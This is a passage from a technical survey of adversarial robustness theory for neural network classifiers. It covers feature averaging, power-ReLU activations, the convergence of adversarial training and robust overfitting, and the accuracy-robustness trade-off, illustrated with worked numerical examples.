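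However, every training point now lies exactly at the threshold where the other d − 1 neurons switch on. An attacker can switch on all d/2 neurons of the opposite class by moving an input slightly towards their training points at once. Each neuron contributes 4/d, so together they change the output from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2, or about 2.8/√d of the input's norm. At d = 10,000 this is 2.8%, while the first network withstands perturbations of almost 50%.

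The general theorem covers n training points of norm √d whose pairwise inner products are at most B in absolute value, where n is at most (d + 1)/(3(B + 1)). It applies to two-layer ReLU networks of any width that satisfy the KKT conditions. An attacker can flip the prediction on every training point with a single vector proportional to the sum of all yᵢxᵢ, subtracting it from the positive examples and adding it to the negative ones. If each class contains at least a fraction c of the examples, the vector's length is at most of order 1/(c√n) times the input norm.

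For random points in 10,000 dimensions, the limit on n allows only about a dozen examples. Vardi and colleagues relaxed this limit by showing that only the points with yᵢ f(xᵢ) = 1 need to be nearly perpendicular. The theorem also concerns perturbations of the training points, not of new inputs.

Vardi and colleagues also trained networks on random points with random labels, using input dimensions d from 100 to 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples. A single perturbation, much shorter than the inputs, flipped the classification of every point whose output was within 10% of the smallest margin. These points made up at least 92% of the data. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. They trained until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰ to get close to the theoretical limit, which is much further than practitioners normally go.

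### Accurate and fragile at any width

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to new inputs and large training sets. Their data come from k equally likely clusters whose centres μⱼ have norm √d. Each input is a centre plus normal noise with standard deviation σ of at most 1 per coordinate, and every point in a cluster has the same label. If B is now the largest size of an inner product between two centres, the clusters must satisfy

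k · (B + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10

The training set size n must be at least k(ln d)², which is enough to include every cluster with high probability. It also has an upper limit, but that limit grows faster than any power of d.

Under these assumptions, with high probability over the training set, every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the KKT conditions has low generalisation error. This holds for any width, so even networks with far more parameters than examples do not overfit harmfully.

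The same networks all fail under a single perturbation z, proportional to the sum of all yⱼμⱼ. Subtracting yz from a fresh example (x, y) flips the prediction with probability close to 1. When both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, z has length of order √(d/k), about 1/√k of an example's norm. Yet Frei and colleagues also construct a network with k neurons that classifies the data accurately and withstands perturbations of length up to √d/8.

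The perturbation depends only on the data source, so it works on almost every input and on every network that gradient flow might reach. This matches the universal perturbations seen in practice and the finding that adversarial examples for one network often fool others.

For each cluster, the proof sums the coefficients of its examples in the neurons' weights, and shows that these sums are of the same order across clusters. A new input is nearly perpendicular to the other clusters' centres, so its own cluster determines the output and the prediction is correct. But moving the input towards any other centre still changes the output, and an attacker can combine all k directions.

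These over-parametrised networks have guaranteed generalisation but are fragile outside the lazy regime. Widening them does not make them more robust, even beyond the nd parameters that the law of robustness requires.

### An example with a hundred clusters

Suppose d = 10,000 and there are k = 100 perpendicular centres μⱼ of norm 100, with 50 in each class, and every input lies at a centre. The averaging classifier is w · x, where w = (1/d) Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ. At the centre μⱼ, the other 99 terms vanish and the output is yⱼ, so every prediction is correct.

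The length of w is √100 · 100/10,000 = 0.1, so a step of length 10 along w in the appropriate direction, which is 10% of the input's norm, takes the output from ±1 to zero. The step adds 1% of each of the 50 centres in the opposite class and subtracts 1% of each of the 50 in the input's own class. Each of these changes affects the output by only 0.01, but together they reduce it to zero. Random noise of the same length would typically change the output by about 0.01.

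Frei and colleagues' robust network has one neuron per cluster, with weights 4μⱼ/d and bias −2. At the centre μⱼ, neuron j outputs 4 − 2 = 2, while every other neuron receives −2 and stays off. Each weight vector has length 0.04, so a perturbation shorter than 2/0.04 = 50, or 50% of the norm, cannot turn off the correct neuron or turn on another. The centres are 141 apart, so no classifier can protect all of them against perturbations longer than half that distance, about 71% of the norm.

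A rough comparison, which is not in the paper, shows how strongly the margin problem favours averaging. Both solutions are scaled to output exactly ±1 at every centre, and each neuron's weights are divided between the two layers to minimise the sum of their squares. With one neuron per cluster, the squared weights and biases total about 200, almost all of it from the biases. A network with two neurons, one for the sum of each class's centres, has a total of only 0.28 and is as fragile as the averaging classifier. If the inputs are rescaled to norm 1, the totals are 447 and 28, so averaging still requires much smaller weights.

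### Feature averaging

Frei and colleagues proved that the trained network is fragile but did not identify the function it computes. Min and Vidal (*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, 2024) conjectured that training from very small weights leads to the two-neuron averaging function. Li, Pan and colleagues (*Feature Averaging*) proved this later that year in a similar setting.

The proof follows gradient descent for a finite number of steps. This matters because convergence to a KKT point can be extremely slow. The distance can shrink only like 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

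Li and colleagues use perpendicular centres of norm √d and noise with standard deviation 1 per coordinate, so the noise is about as long as the centres. They fix the output weights and start the other weights close to zero. After on the order of 1/η steps, where η is the step size, every neuron with a positive output weight points almost exactly along the sum of the positive centres, and the other neurons point along the sum of the negative centres. The network then classifies almost every new input correctly, but a perturbation of order 1/√k of the norm reduces its accuracy almost to zero.

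The proof requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of examples n to be at least of order k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. If the constants were 1, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. In simulations, however, averaging appeared with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

### Finer labels

Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels can prevent averaging. They trained a similar network to predict which of the k clusters an input belongs to, then added up the cluster probabilities within each class to get the original two-class prediction. With these labels, gradient descent aligns each neuron with a single centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of a constant fraction of the input's norm.

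Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct a network in which neuron j points along the cluster centre μⱼ plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network predicts the clusters almost perfectly but still fails under perturbations of about 1/√k of the input norm. Gradient descent does not reach this network, so its implicit bias favours robustness when the labels are finer.

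For a test on images, they trained ResNet18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either the usual ten classes or two merged classes. The merged classes were odd and even digits for MNIST, and the first five and last five categories for CIFAR-10. On both datasets, the networks trained with ten classes kept more of their two-class accuracy as the perturbations grew.

However, finer labels do not always remove fragility. AlexNet learned to distinguish 1,000 classes and was still easy to fool, possibly because a single class can contain many features that training averages. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition more robust, which fits this explanation.

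### A different activation function

Min and Vidal kept the original labels and changed the activation function instead. In their network, a neuron with weights w computes

σ(w · x)^q/‖w‖^(q−1)

where q = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. For an input of norm 1, this is the ReLU's output multiplied by the cosine of the angle between w and x, raised to the power q − 1. A larger q therefore weakens a neuron's response to inputs that point in other directions.

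Raising the ReLU to the power q makes it harder for an attacker to combine many small effects. Take a network with a hundred perpendicular centres of norm 1, one neuron per centre and no biases, and an input at one of the centres. Adding 2% of each of the 50 centres in the opposite class gives a perturbation with 14% of the input's norm. With the ordinary ReLU, this changes the output by 50 × 0.02 = 1, enough to cancel the original output. With q = 3, the change is only 50 × 0.02³ = 0.0004. The attacker then does better by moving the input straight towards one opposite centre, which requires a perturbation with about 71% of the input's norm to reach the decision boundary.

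The activation also affects what each neuron learns. When the starting weights are very small, neurons change direction before they grow. Min and Vidal showed that each centre on a neuron's active side then pulls or pushes it with a strength proportional to the cosine between them, raised to the power q − 1. With the ReLU (q = 1), all these centres have equal influence, so a neuron turns towards the average of its class. With q = 3, a centre at a cosine of 0.3 has nine times the influence of one at 0.1, and the neuron turns towards the nearest centre. With q = 2, influence is proportional to the cosine, so the nearest centre gains no relative advantage, which probably explains why the later convergence theorem requires q > 2.

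In 2024, Min and Vidal proved robustness only for networks whose weights they had chosen by hand. Simulations supported the conjecture that gradient flow finds such networks, but it remained unproven. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the conjecture for q > 2 when the clusters are tight enough. The trained network is accurate, and the perturbation it withstands approaches 71% of the norm as the clusters tighten. They also proved that no classifier can do better on such data.

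The 2025 theorem is restrictive. It assumes the squared loss, equal numbers of examples from each cluster and perpendicular centres. Every centre must also have at least one neuron that starts clearly closer to it than to the other centres of its class. Random starting weights do not meet this condition in high dimension, because they are nearly perpendicular to all the centres. The starting weights must also be extremely small, of order 10⁻⁸⁰ (ignoring constants and logarithms) if there are ten clusters and the noise is a tenth as long as the centres. In experiments, gradient descent still found the robust classifier from random starting weights.

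In the 2024 paper, Min and Vidal also trained networks on real images, with ordinary rather than very small starting weights. One task was to separate odd from even MNIST digits, and another was to sort Caltech256 photographs into ten artificial groups using features from a pretrained network. Larger values of q made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate on clean images. But the MNIST neurons did not align with individual digits, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement.

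### How much depends on the clusters

Frei and colleagues' theorem requires very tight clusters at realistic dimensions. In the example with a hundred clusters and 10,000 dimensions, its condition allows noise only about 0.24% as long as the centres. For noise as long as the centres, the condition requires about eight billion dimensions for a hundred perpendicular clusters. These limits probably come from the method of proof, since Li and colleagues observed averaging with noise of that length in 3,072 dimensions.

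The centres must also be nearly perpendicular, with cosines no larger in magnitude than about 1/(10k). Real data can violate this condition after routine preprocessing. Subtracting the average image makes the centres of ten equally common clusters sum to zero, and if the centres have equal norms, their average pairwise cosine is −1/9. This violation makes little difference to the averaging classifier, whose prediction flips at 33% of the norm for centres in this symmetric arrangement, compared with 32% for perpendicular ones.

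Similarity within a class matters much more. Suppose that centres in the same class have a cosine of β with each other, while centres in opposite classes remain perpendicular. With equal numbers in each class, a calculation like the one above shows that the averaging classifier flips at a fraction

√((1 + (k/2 − 1)β)/k)

of the norm. For a hundred clusters, this fraction rises from 10% at β = 0 to 33% at β = 0.2. As k grows, it tends to √(β/2) instead of zero. Averaging therefore does the most harm when the clusters in a class have nothing in common, as with odd digits or arbitrary groups of photographs. The image experiments described above all use such classes, which makes them favourable tests of the theory. Min and Vidal did report that their activation also improved robustness on ordinary ten-digit classification.

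Correlation between features can also make averaging more likely. *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow* (Simsek et al., 2025) studies a regression problem whose target depends on k directions with a common inner product β. When β is below a threshold of the form c/(c + k), the solution that averages the directions is a saddle point, which training can leave. Above the threshold, that solution becomes a minimum. If classification behaves the same way, averaging becomes harder to avoid as the features of a class become more alike, but it also does less damage.

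Averaging also seems too weak to explain the smallest adversarial perturbations. With ten clusters, it makes a network fail at perturbations of about 32% of the input's norm, but Szegedy and colleagues fooled an MNIST network with about 17%. To reach the 1% that fooled AlexNet, averaging would need about 10,000 perpendicular clusters. Natural images may contain that many distinct features, but the theorems don't provide a way to count them.

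The robustness theorems cover only two-layer networks, although convergence to KKT points also holds for deeper ReLU networks of a suitable form. Min and Vidal's 2025 simulations with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions suggest that depth alone does not help. A four-layer network, a tanh network and a linear classifier were all much less robust than the two-layer network with q = 3. However, a linear classifier can separate these clusters. Frei and colleagues conjecture that their results also hold when there are too many clusters for a linear classifier to separate.

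The assumptions may fit a pretrained network's features better than raw pixels, because these features often form compact clusters. Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, use this structure to seek certified robustness, a proof that no perturbation below a given size changes the prediction. But a classifier that is robust to changes in the features can still be fragile to changes in the image if the pretrained network turns small pixel changes into large feature changes.

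## The case that adversarial training restores the guarantee

Ordinary training does not penalise fragility, so it may be unfair to judge wide networks by its results. Adversarial training changes the objective. It looks for the weights that minimise

(1/n) · Σ max ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

where ℓ is the loss and each maximum runs over all perturbations δ of length at most R. In every round, an attack algorithm searches for the worst perturbation of each training example. Gradient descent then takes one step on the perturbed examples, treating them as fixed.

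To guarantee robustness, adversarial training must converge, reach low robust error on the training examples, and also achieve low robust error on new examples. In 2019 and 2020, theorists proved convergence and low robust training loss for very wide lazy networks. Low robust test error is harder to establish. Existing proofs of it assume very particular data, and in practice robust test error can rise while robust training loss is still falling.

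### Convergence to the best nearby network

The usual convergence proofs fail for adversarial training because the attack changes the loss function after every step, and a tiny change in the weights can change a perturbed example abruptly. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by using online learning theory, which studies a learner who faces a new loss function in each round, possibly chosen by an opponent.

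Let g be any fixed network near the starting weights. In the lazy regime, each round's loss is nearly convex in the weights. On a sequence of convex losses, the average loss of gradient descent is eventually at most ε above that of any fixed choice, including g. The loss of g on the perturbed examples is no greater than its robust loss, which is its loss under the worst perturbations. The average loss during training is therefore at most the robust loss of g plus ε, and g can be the most robust network near the start.

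For ReLU networks with H trained layers, the theorem requires a projection step that keeps each layer's weights within C/√m of their starting values. It needs about C²H²/ε² training steps and a width m of order C⁹H¹⁶/ε⁷, or d² if that is larger. Doubling H multiplies the first of these widths by about 65,000. For two-layer networks with a smooth activation, Gao and colleagues need no projection, and a width of order C⁴/ε² is enough.

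The guarantee covers only the attack used during training, so a stronger attack may still succeed. It also applies to the best round of training, which may not be the last. Most importantly, it compares the trained network with the best one nearby, which may itself be fragile.

### Whether a robust network lies near the start

To show that the best nearby network is robust, Gao and colleagues assume that the NTK can represent a function that fits every training example and all its permitted perturbations as closely as desired. They then prove that a wide enough network can approximate this function while each neuron moves by only a multiple of 1/√m. The perturbations can be large, since their radius R only has to be less than half the distance between examples with different labels, so that the balls around those examples do not touch.

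Wang and colleagues replied in 2022 that this assumption may be false, because they had proved that every network in their lazy ball is vulnerable to perturbations of about 1/√d of the input's norm. Gao and colleagues, unlike them, use a smooth activation and tie the output weights together in opposite pairs, but Wang and colleagues set these differences aside as potentially unimportant.

The pairing matters a great deal because it makes the network's initial output zero. By the earlier construction with mirrored pairs, the ball then contains a robust network whenever a flat boundary separates the classes with margin γ₀. That network's output is about C/2 times the input's signed distance from the boundary, so if C = 2/(γ₀ − R), the output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least about 1 everywhere within R of an example. For γ₀ = 0.3 and perturbations of 10% of the norm, C is 10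 in any dimension, and a large enough C makes the logistic loss as small as desired. The same construction works for smooth increasing activations. Combined with the convergence theorem for two-layer networks, this calculation (which is in neither paper) implies that adversarial training reaches a low robust training loss on such data.

The assumption also does not limit the size of the function, so it does not limit C, whereas Wang and colleagues keep C fixed as d grows. Gao and colleagues prove that a suitable function exists for one activation, the squared ReLU, provided that no two examples with different labels are equal or opposite, even after perturbation. The width is then of order 1/ε^(d+1), or about 10⁷⁸⁵ neurons for d = 784 and ε = 0.1. Wang and colleagues' theorem applies only to widths up to about exp(d^0.24), which is far smaller in high dimension.

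So the two results do not contradict each other, but the objection is correct for independent starting weights and a fixed C. In that case it is stronger than Wang and colleagues claim. They contrast their bound on robust test error with Gao and colleagues' bound on robust training error, but their corollary also applies to training error. It holds for any data distribution on the sphere, including one that draws only from the n training examples, as long as these were chosen independently of the starting weights. Lazy networks of this kind therefore have a robust error of at least 0.9 on their own training set, and adversarial training can only converge to the best of a set of fragile networks. Gao and colleagues' theorem for deep networks also uses independent starting weights, so it may be vacuous for the same reason.

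### What separated examples make possible

A year later, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed both the assumption about the kernel and the exponential dependence on d. They study two-layer ReLU networks with independent starting weights and ordinary adversarial training, without a projection step. Inputs have norm 1, and any two training examples, even with the same label, must be at least a distance Δ apart. Define

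κ = Δ(Δ − 2R)

which is positive when the perturbation is shorter than half the separation. Zhang and colleagues prove that the robust training loss against the attack used in training falls to ε, with a width polynomial in d and (n/ε)^(1/κ). The number of steps is also polynomial in (n/ε)^(1/κ). For random inputs in high dimension Δ is about 1.22, so perturbations of 5% of the norm give κ ≈ 1.4.

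The quantity κ comes from the function that the proof uses for comparison,

f*(x) = Σ yᵢ q(xᵢ · x), summed over i = 1, …, n

Here q is a polynomial that is close to 1 when x is within R of the example xᵢ, and close to 0 when x is at least Δ − R away. For vectors of norm 1, these distances correspond to inner products of 1 − R²/2 and 1 − (Δ − R)²/2. The polynomial must therefore drop from near 1 to near 0 over an interval of length κ/2, and a shorter interval requires a higher degree. Zhang and colleagues use a degree of up to (24/κ) · ln(48n/ε) and show that a wide network can approximate f* while its weights stay close to their initial values.

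The width is polynomial for a fixed κ, but the exponent is very large. For 50,000 examples, ε = 0.1 and κ = 1.4, the polynomial used in the proof has a degree of about 290, and the bound on its coefficients, which determines the width, exceeds 10⁵⁰⁰. When examples lie closer together, κ is smaller and both numbers are larger. Zhang and colleagues hope to replace the exponential dependence on 1/κ with a polynomial one.

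The comparison function also memorises the data. Its output is close to zero at any new input that is at least Δ − R from every training example, much like Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's network with one neuron per example. Adversarial training may well find a better function, but the theorem guarantees only that it does about as well as this one on the training set.

Wang and colleagues' theorem does not rule this result out, even though the starting weights are independent, because Zhang and colleagues scale the network differently. They give each neuron an output weight of ±1/m^(1/3) and hidden weights of variance 1/m, so the untrained network's output vanishes as the width grows. In Wang and colleagues' scaling, this lets each neuron move by up to a multiple of 1/m^(1/6), which is m^(1/3) times further than the theorem's ball permits. The untrained network's gradient is small compared with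 the learned function once m is well above d^1.5, which is about 22,000 neurons for MNIST.

The network remains in the lazy regime, where its output stays close to a linear function of its weights. For a given input, at most a constant multiple of m^(5/6) neurons switch on or off, a share of the total that vanishes as the width m grows. A network can therefore be nearly linear in its weights and still be robust on the training set.

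Fitting every perturbed version of n examples also takes more capacity than fitting the examples alone, for which about n parameters are enough. Gao and colleagues prove that if a class of functions can robustly fit any n examples more than 2R apart, its VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) must be at least of order nd. Their proof takes n/2 centres far apart and puts d points very close to each one. However these points are labelled, a plane separates the two labels around each centre, and a ball of radius R on each side covers the points with that label. A class that can give every ball its own label can therefore label all nd/2 points in any way.

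For networks of fixed depth, this implies nearly nd parameters. The law of robustness gives the same number, but Gao and colleagues need neither noisy labels nor isoperimetry. But their proof relies on balls that almost touch, so it doesn't cover the perturbations that matter most in practice, which are well below half the distance between examples.

### When robust test error rises during training

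Low robust training loss does not ensure low robust test error. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes robust overfitting, a pattern that Rice and colleagues reported under that name in 2020. Late in adversarial training, often just after a cut in the step size, accuracy on perturbed test examples falls while the robust training loss keeps decreasing.

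In *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023), Fu and Wang extended the NTK analysis to adversarial training. For the squared loss, they derived a closed formula for the training path of an infinitely wide network, and found that even such a network loses the robustness it had gained if adversarial training is prolonged. Gao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues prove convergence in the same regime, but the results are compatible because the convergence theorems concern the training set and the best round. Together, the results suggest that early stopping matters for adversarial training, as it does for ordinary training on noisy labels.

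Xu and Zhang offer an explanation based on curvature. They treat the weights at each stage of training as a random draw from a normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, and bound the expected robust loss on new data. Their bound contains the term

½ · trace(HΣ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the adversarial training loss. The term is large when the weights vary a lot in directions in which the loss is sharply curved. Cutting the step size reduces the variation in those directions, so the term falls, which matches the brief jump in robust accuracy seen in practice. But the curvature keeps growing as training continues, and eventually it outweighs the reduced variation.

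This also suggests why adversarial weight perturbation, a method that favours flatter regions of the loss, narrows the gap between robust training and test performance. Xu and Zhang find that it may penalise curvature too heavily, which makes optimisation somewhat worse. Their bound allows perturbations of any fixed size, but it assumes normally distributed weights and a loss that is approximately quadratic nearby, and they estimate the curvature from networks during training. The bound provides evidence about why robust overfitting happens, but does not guarantee that a given network will avoid it.

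Extra width may not help either. Hassani and Javanmard concluded in 2022 that over-parametrisation can raise the robust error of adversarially trained random features models. Gao and colleagues noted in 2019 that greater capacity reduced the robust training loss in experiments but improved robustness on new data much less. More parameters make it easier to fit the perturbed training set, but the convergence theorems already solve that part of the problem.

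### Learning robust features instead of fragile ones

Outside the lazy regime, adversarial training can affect which features a network learns. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute its success to what they call feature purification, in which adversarial training removes fragile components from the learned features. They study a two-class problem whose inputs are sparse combinations of hidden features. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, instead use image-like data with two types of feature.

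In their model, an image consists of patches, each a list of d numbers. Every class has a robust feature and a fragile feature, which are perpendicular vectors of length 1. A few patches of an image contain its class's robust feature, like the ears of a cat, with a large strength α. Many more contain the fragile feature, like faint texture in the fur, with a much smaller strength β. Every patch also contains random noise, whose length is of the same order as β.

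A two-layer convolutional network applies the same filters to every patch. Near zero, the activation function is proportional to the cube of its input, so training moves a filter w towards the fragile feature v at a rate proportional to (w · v)² times the sum of β³ over the fragile patches. The rate for the robust feature has the same form, with α³ summed over the robust patches. Li and Li assume that the fragile sum is much larger, and prove that ordinary training then learns mainly the fragile features. An attacker can fool the network by removing the fragile feature of the true class and inserting that of another class.

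In adversarial training, a one-step attack perturbs every training example before each update. The attack can change each number in a patch by an amount comparable to β. This is enough to cancel a fragile feature but barely affects a robust one, because α is much larger. The fragile features no longer help reduce the loss, so the filters align with the robust features instead. Li and Li prove that adversarial training suppresses the fragile features and strengthens the robust ones in this way. Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) support this account of what the networks learn.

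The assumption about the two sums is restrictive. If a robust feature is ten times as strong as a fragile one, an image must have far more than a thousand fragile patches for every robust patch. The network also does not have to be over-parametrised, because its width grows only with powers of log d, while the number of examples can be any large polynomial in d.

The perturbations are small in each coordinate but not in Euclidean norm. Under the assumptions, the fragile patches account for most of an input's norm. Suppose β equals the length of the noise in a patch, and the attacker shifts half of every fragile feature to another class, making the two classes equally strong. By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, the norm of this perturbation is about 50% of the input's. The theorem therefore explains how a network can depend on the wrong features, but not why perturbations of 1%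 of the norm can fool it.

One advantage of Li and Li's data over earlier models is that adversarial training makes a difference. They point out that, for a linear classifier on two noisy clusters, adversarial training against Euclidean perturbations converges to the same direction as ordinary training. Ordinary training already gives a robust classifier in that setting, so a proof that adversarial training succeeds there does not show why it is needed.

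### A guarantee for a simplified vision transformer

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, prove bounds on both robust training loss and robust test error. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines them using attention weights, which depend on the patches. The bounds apply to a simplified version with one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. In each input, one patch contains one of two perpendicular signals of length s, and the signal determines the label. The other patches contain only random noise.

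The attacker may move every patch by up to r. Write ρ for s divided by the typical length of a noise patch, and let c be a constant. If the dimension and the number of examples are large enough and r is at most a certain fraction of s, adversarial training reaches a robust training loss of at most ε. With high probability, the error on clean test inputs is then at most exp(−c d ρ²), and the robust test error is at most

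exp(−c d ρ² (1 − r/s)²)

When signal and noise patches have the same length, r/s is also the perturbation's size as a fraction of the whole input's norm. A perturbation half the signal's length reduces the exponent to a quarter of its clean value, but the error is still tiny when d is large.

When the perturbation size r is below about s divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, the attention learns to pick out the signal, and training proceeds much as it would without an attack. Larger perturbations, up to the order of s, prevent the attention from learning. Its weights stay nearly equal across patches, so the transformer reduces to a linear model. This model can still be robust but needs more data, with n of order 1/(ερ²) instead of 1/ρ². Above that range of perturbations, the generalisation error becomes large.

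The theorem requires a dimension far higher than those used in practice. Ignoring constants and logarithms, its conditions imply that each patch has at least n⁴/ε⁴ coordinates, which is 10¹² for n = 100 examples and ε = 0.1. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that experiments on synthetic data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with the predicted conditions.

The overfitting in this model is also milder than the name suggests, because all the labels are correct and the network overfits only the random patches. The result therefore does not address the damage done by fitting wrong labels. Small attacks barely change the training path, so ordinary training would probably also give a robust transformer on the same data. The theorem shows that adversarial training preserves good generalisation here, but not that it repairs a fragile network.

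### The exact path for linear predictors

For models that depend on the input only through w · x, the effect of adversarial training can be calculated directly. A perturbation of length R changes w · x by at most R‖w‖, so the squared loss under the worst attack is

(|w · x − y| + R‖w‖)²

Multiplying this out gives the ordinary squared error plus R²‖w‖² and 2R‖w‖ · |w · x − y|. Both extra terms penalise long weight vectors, and the second also grows with the prediction error.

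In *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, Sabelli (2026) derives equations that predict the whole learning curve as the input dimension d grows, for inputs drawn from one or two normal distributions. With one distribution and squared loss, the risk evolves, up to constant factors, as it does in ordinary least squares with a step size and ridge penalty that change during training. If training converges in this setting, the final weights solve a ridge regression, so ordinary training with the right penalty could have found the same predictor. This agrees with Donhauser and colleagues' finding that a ridge penalty improves robustness in linear regression even without label noise.

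However, adversarial training is harder to optimise. For ordinary least squares without noise, a suitable constant step size brings the weights steadily closer to the best solution. Sabelli proves that no constant step size guarantees this when the inputs are adversarially perturbed. This is likely because the loss on individual examples stays positive even at the best solution, so each new example pushes the weights away from it.

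The length of the perturbation stays fixed as d grows, while the norm of an input with independent coordinates of variance 1 is about √d. Sabelli's equations therefore cover the 1/√d scale at which Wang and colleagues' lazy networks fail. But each training step uses a fresh example, so there is no fixed training set to overfit, and robust overfitting cannot occur in this model.

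## Whether accuracy must be given up for robustness

Adversarial training usually costs some accuracy on unperturbed inputs. The most robust published classifier for CIFAR-10 gets about 6% of unperturbed test images wrong, while the best ordinary classifier gets 0.5% wrong. Researchers call this a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but they use the word for four different claims:

- No classifier is both accurate and robust on the data in question.
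- Such a classifier exists, but training finds a different one.
- Finding it takes many more examples than accuracy alone requires.
- The examples are sufficient, but finding it takes an infeasible amount of computation.

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) give nearly the same list in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* and call the possibilities mutually exclusive. That is reasonable for one task and one size of perturbation, but the answer can vary across tasks and sizes.

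Most of the theorems discussed so far support the claim that training fails to find a robust classifier that exists. Wang and colleagues' theorem on lazy networks holds even for data that a linear classifier separates robustly, and Frei and colleagues construct the robust network that gradient flow fails to find. In Hou and colleagues' result on noisy labels, training for too long causes this failure. The law of robustness, under which fitting the data smoothly takes about nd parameters, limits only small models.

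Other results concern data or computation. In the noiseless regression that Donhauser and colleagues study, the harm comes from having too few examples for the number of dimensions. Zhang, Ding and colleagues' simplified transformer needs more examples when the perturbations are larger. Li, Jin and colleagues' exponential lower bound on network size is closest to the claim about computation, because nobody could store or train a network that large.

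### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known argument that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. In its example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is about 3/√d. The attacker may change every feature by up to 2η.

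With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. The average of all the weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 towards the other class moves the mean to −0.03y, and the sign is then wrong 99.9% of the time. This perturbation has length 6, about 6% of the input's norm.

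Combining the strong feature with the weak ones does not solve the problem. Consider the inputs on which the strong feature indicates one class while the weak features follow the distribution of the other. In clean data this happens when the strong feature is wrong, which is 5% of the time. Under attack it happens when the strong feature is right, which is 95% of the time. These two groups of inputs look exactly alike, so a classifier must treat them in the same way. If its clean accuracy is 99%, it can afford to be wrong on at most a fifth of the clean group, so it must follow the weak features on the rest. Under attack it is then right on at most a fifth of 95%, which is 19%. (On the other 5% of attacked inputs every feature indicates the wrong class. A classifier that got those right would make so many mistakes on clean inputs that the limit would not rise.)

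In general, if the strong feature is right with probability p and the clean accuracy is 1 − δ, the robust accuracy is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

Tsipras and colleagues give an upper limit on robust accuracy of 19% for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy, and 76% for one with 96% clean accuracy. A classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches 95% on both measures. Lowering clean accuracy from 99% to 95% therefore raises the limit on robust accuracy from 19% to 95%.

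The bound holds for every classifier, so more data or better algorithms cannot overcome it. The training method still determines which end of the trade-off a classifier reaches. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, with slightly larger η and unlimited data, ordinary training of a linear classifier gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1%, while adversarial training gives 95% for both.

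The pattern was similar on MNIST. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on just the well-correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier. Adversarial training improved the clean accuracy of MNIST networks when there were few training examples, but reduced it with the full training set.

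The problem with the example is that its attack is large enough to shift the weak features to the other class's distribution. By Bayes' rule, a clean input with the same values as a typical attacked one would almost certainly belong to the other class. The perturbation therefore changes the most probable class, which the definition of robust error does not account for. The example is relevant to images only if a faint perturbation can likewise shift the features that determine the class to the other class's distribution.

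### Measured distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classes are too far apart for this. Suppose that any two possible inputs with different labels are at least 2R apart, and let

f(x) = (distance from x to the negative class − distance from x to the positive class)/(2R)

For a positive input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2R, so f is at least 1. For a negative input, f is at most −1. Moving the input changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/R. A perturbation shorter than R therefore cannot change the sign of f, and the classifier makes no errors on clean inputs or on inputs perturbed by less than R.

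Yang and colleagues then measured the separation in four image datasets, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels were 0.212 apart, and no test image was closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. The smallest of these distances is almost seven times the usual perturbation in experiments, which is 0.031 per pixel, or about 6% of a typical image's norm. The ratio was lowest for the house numbers in SVHN, at about three, after they set aside three faulty examples out of 73,257. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic. The example with weak features does not satisfy their condition because its two classes overlap. Its strong feature is sometimes wrong, and its weak features are normally distributed, so they can take any value.

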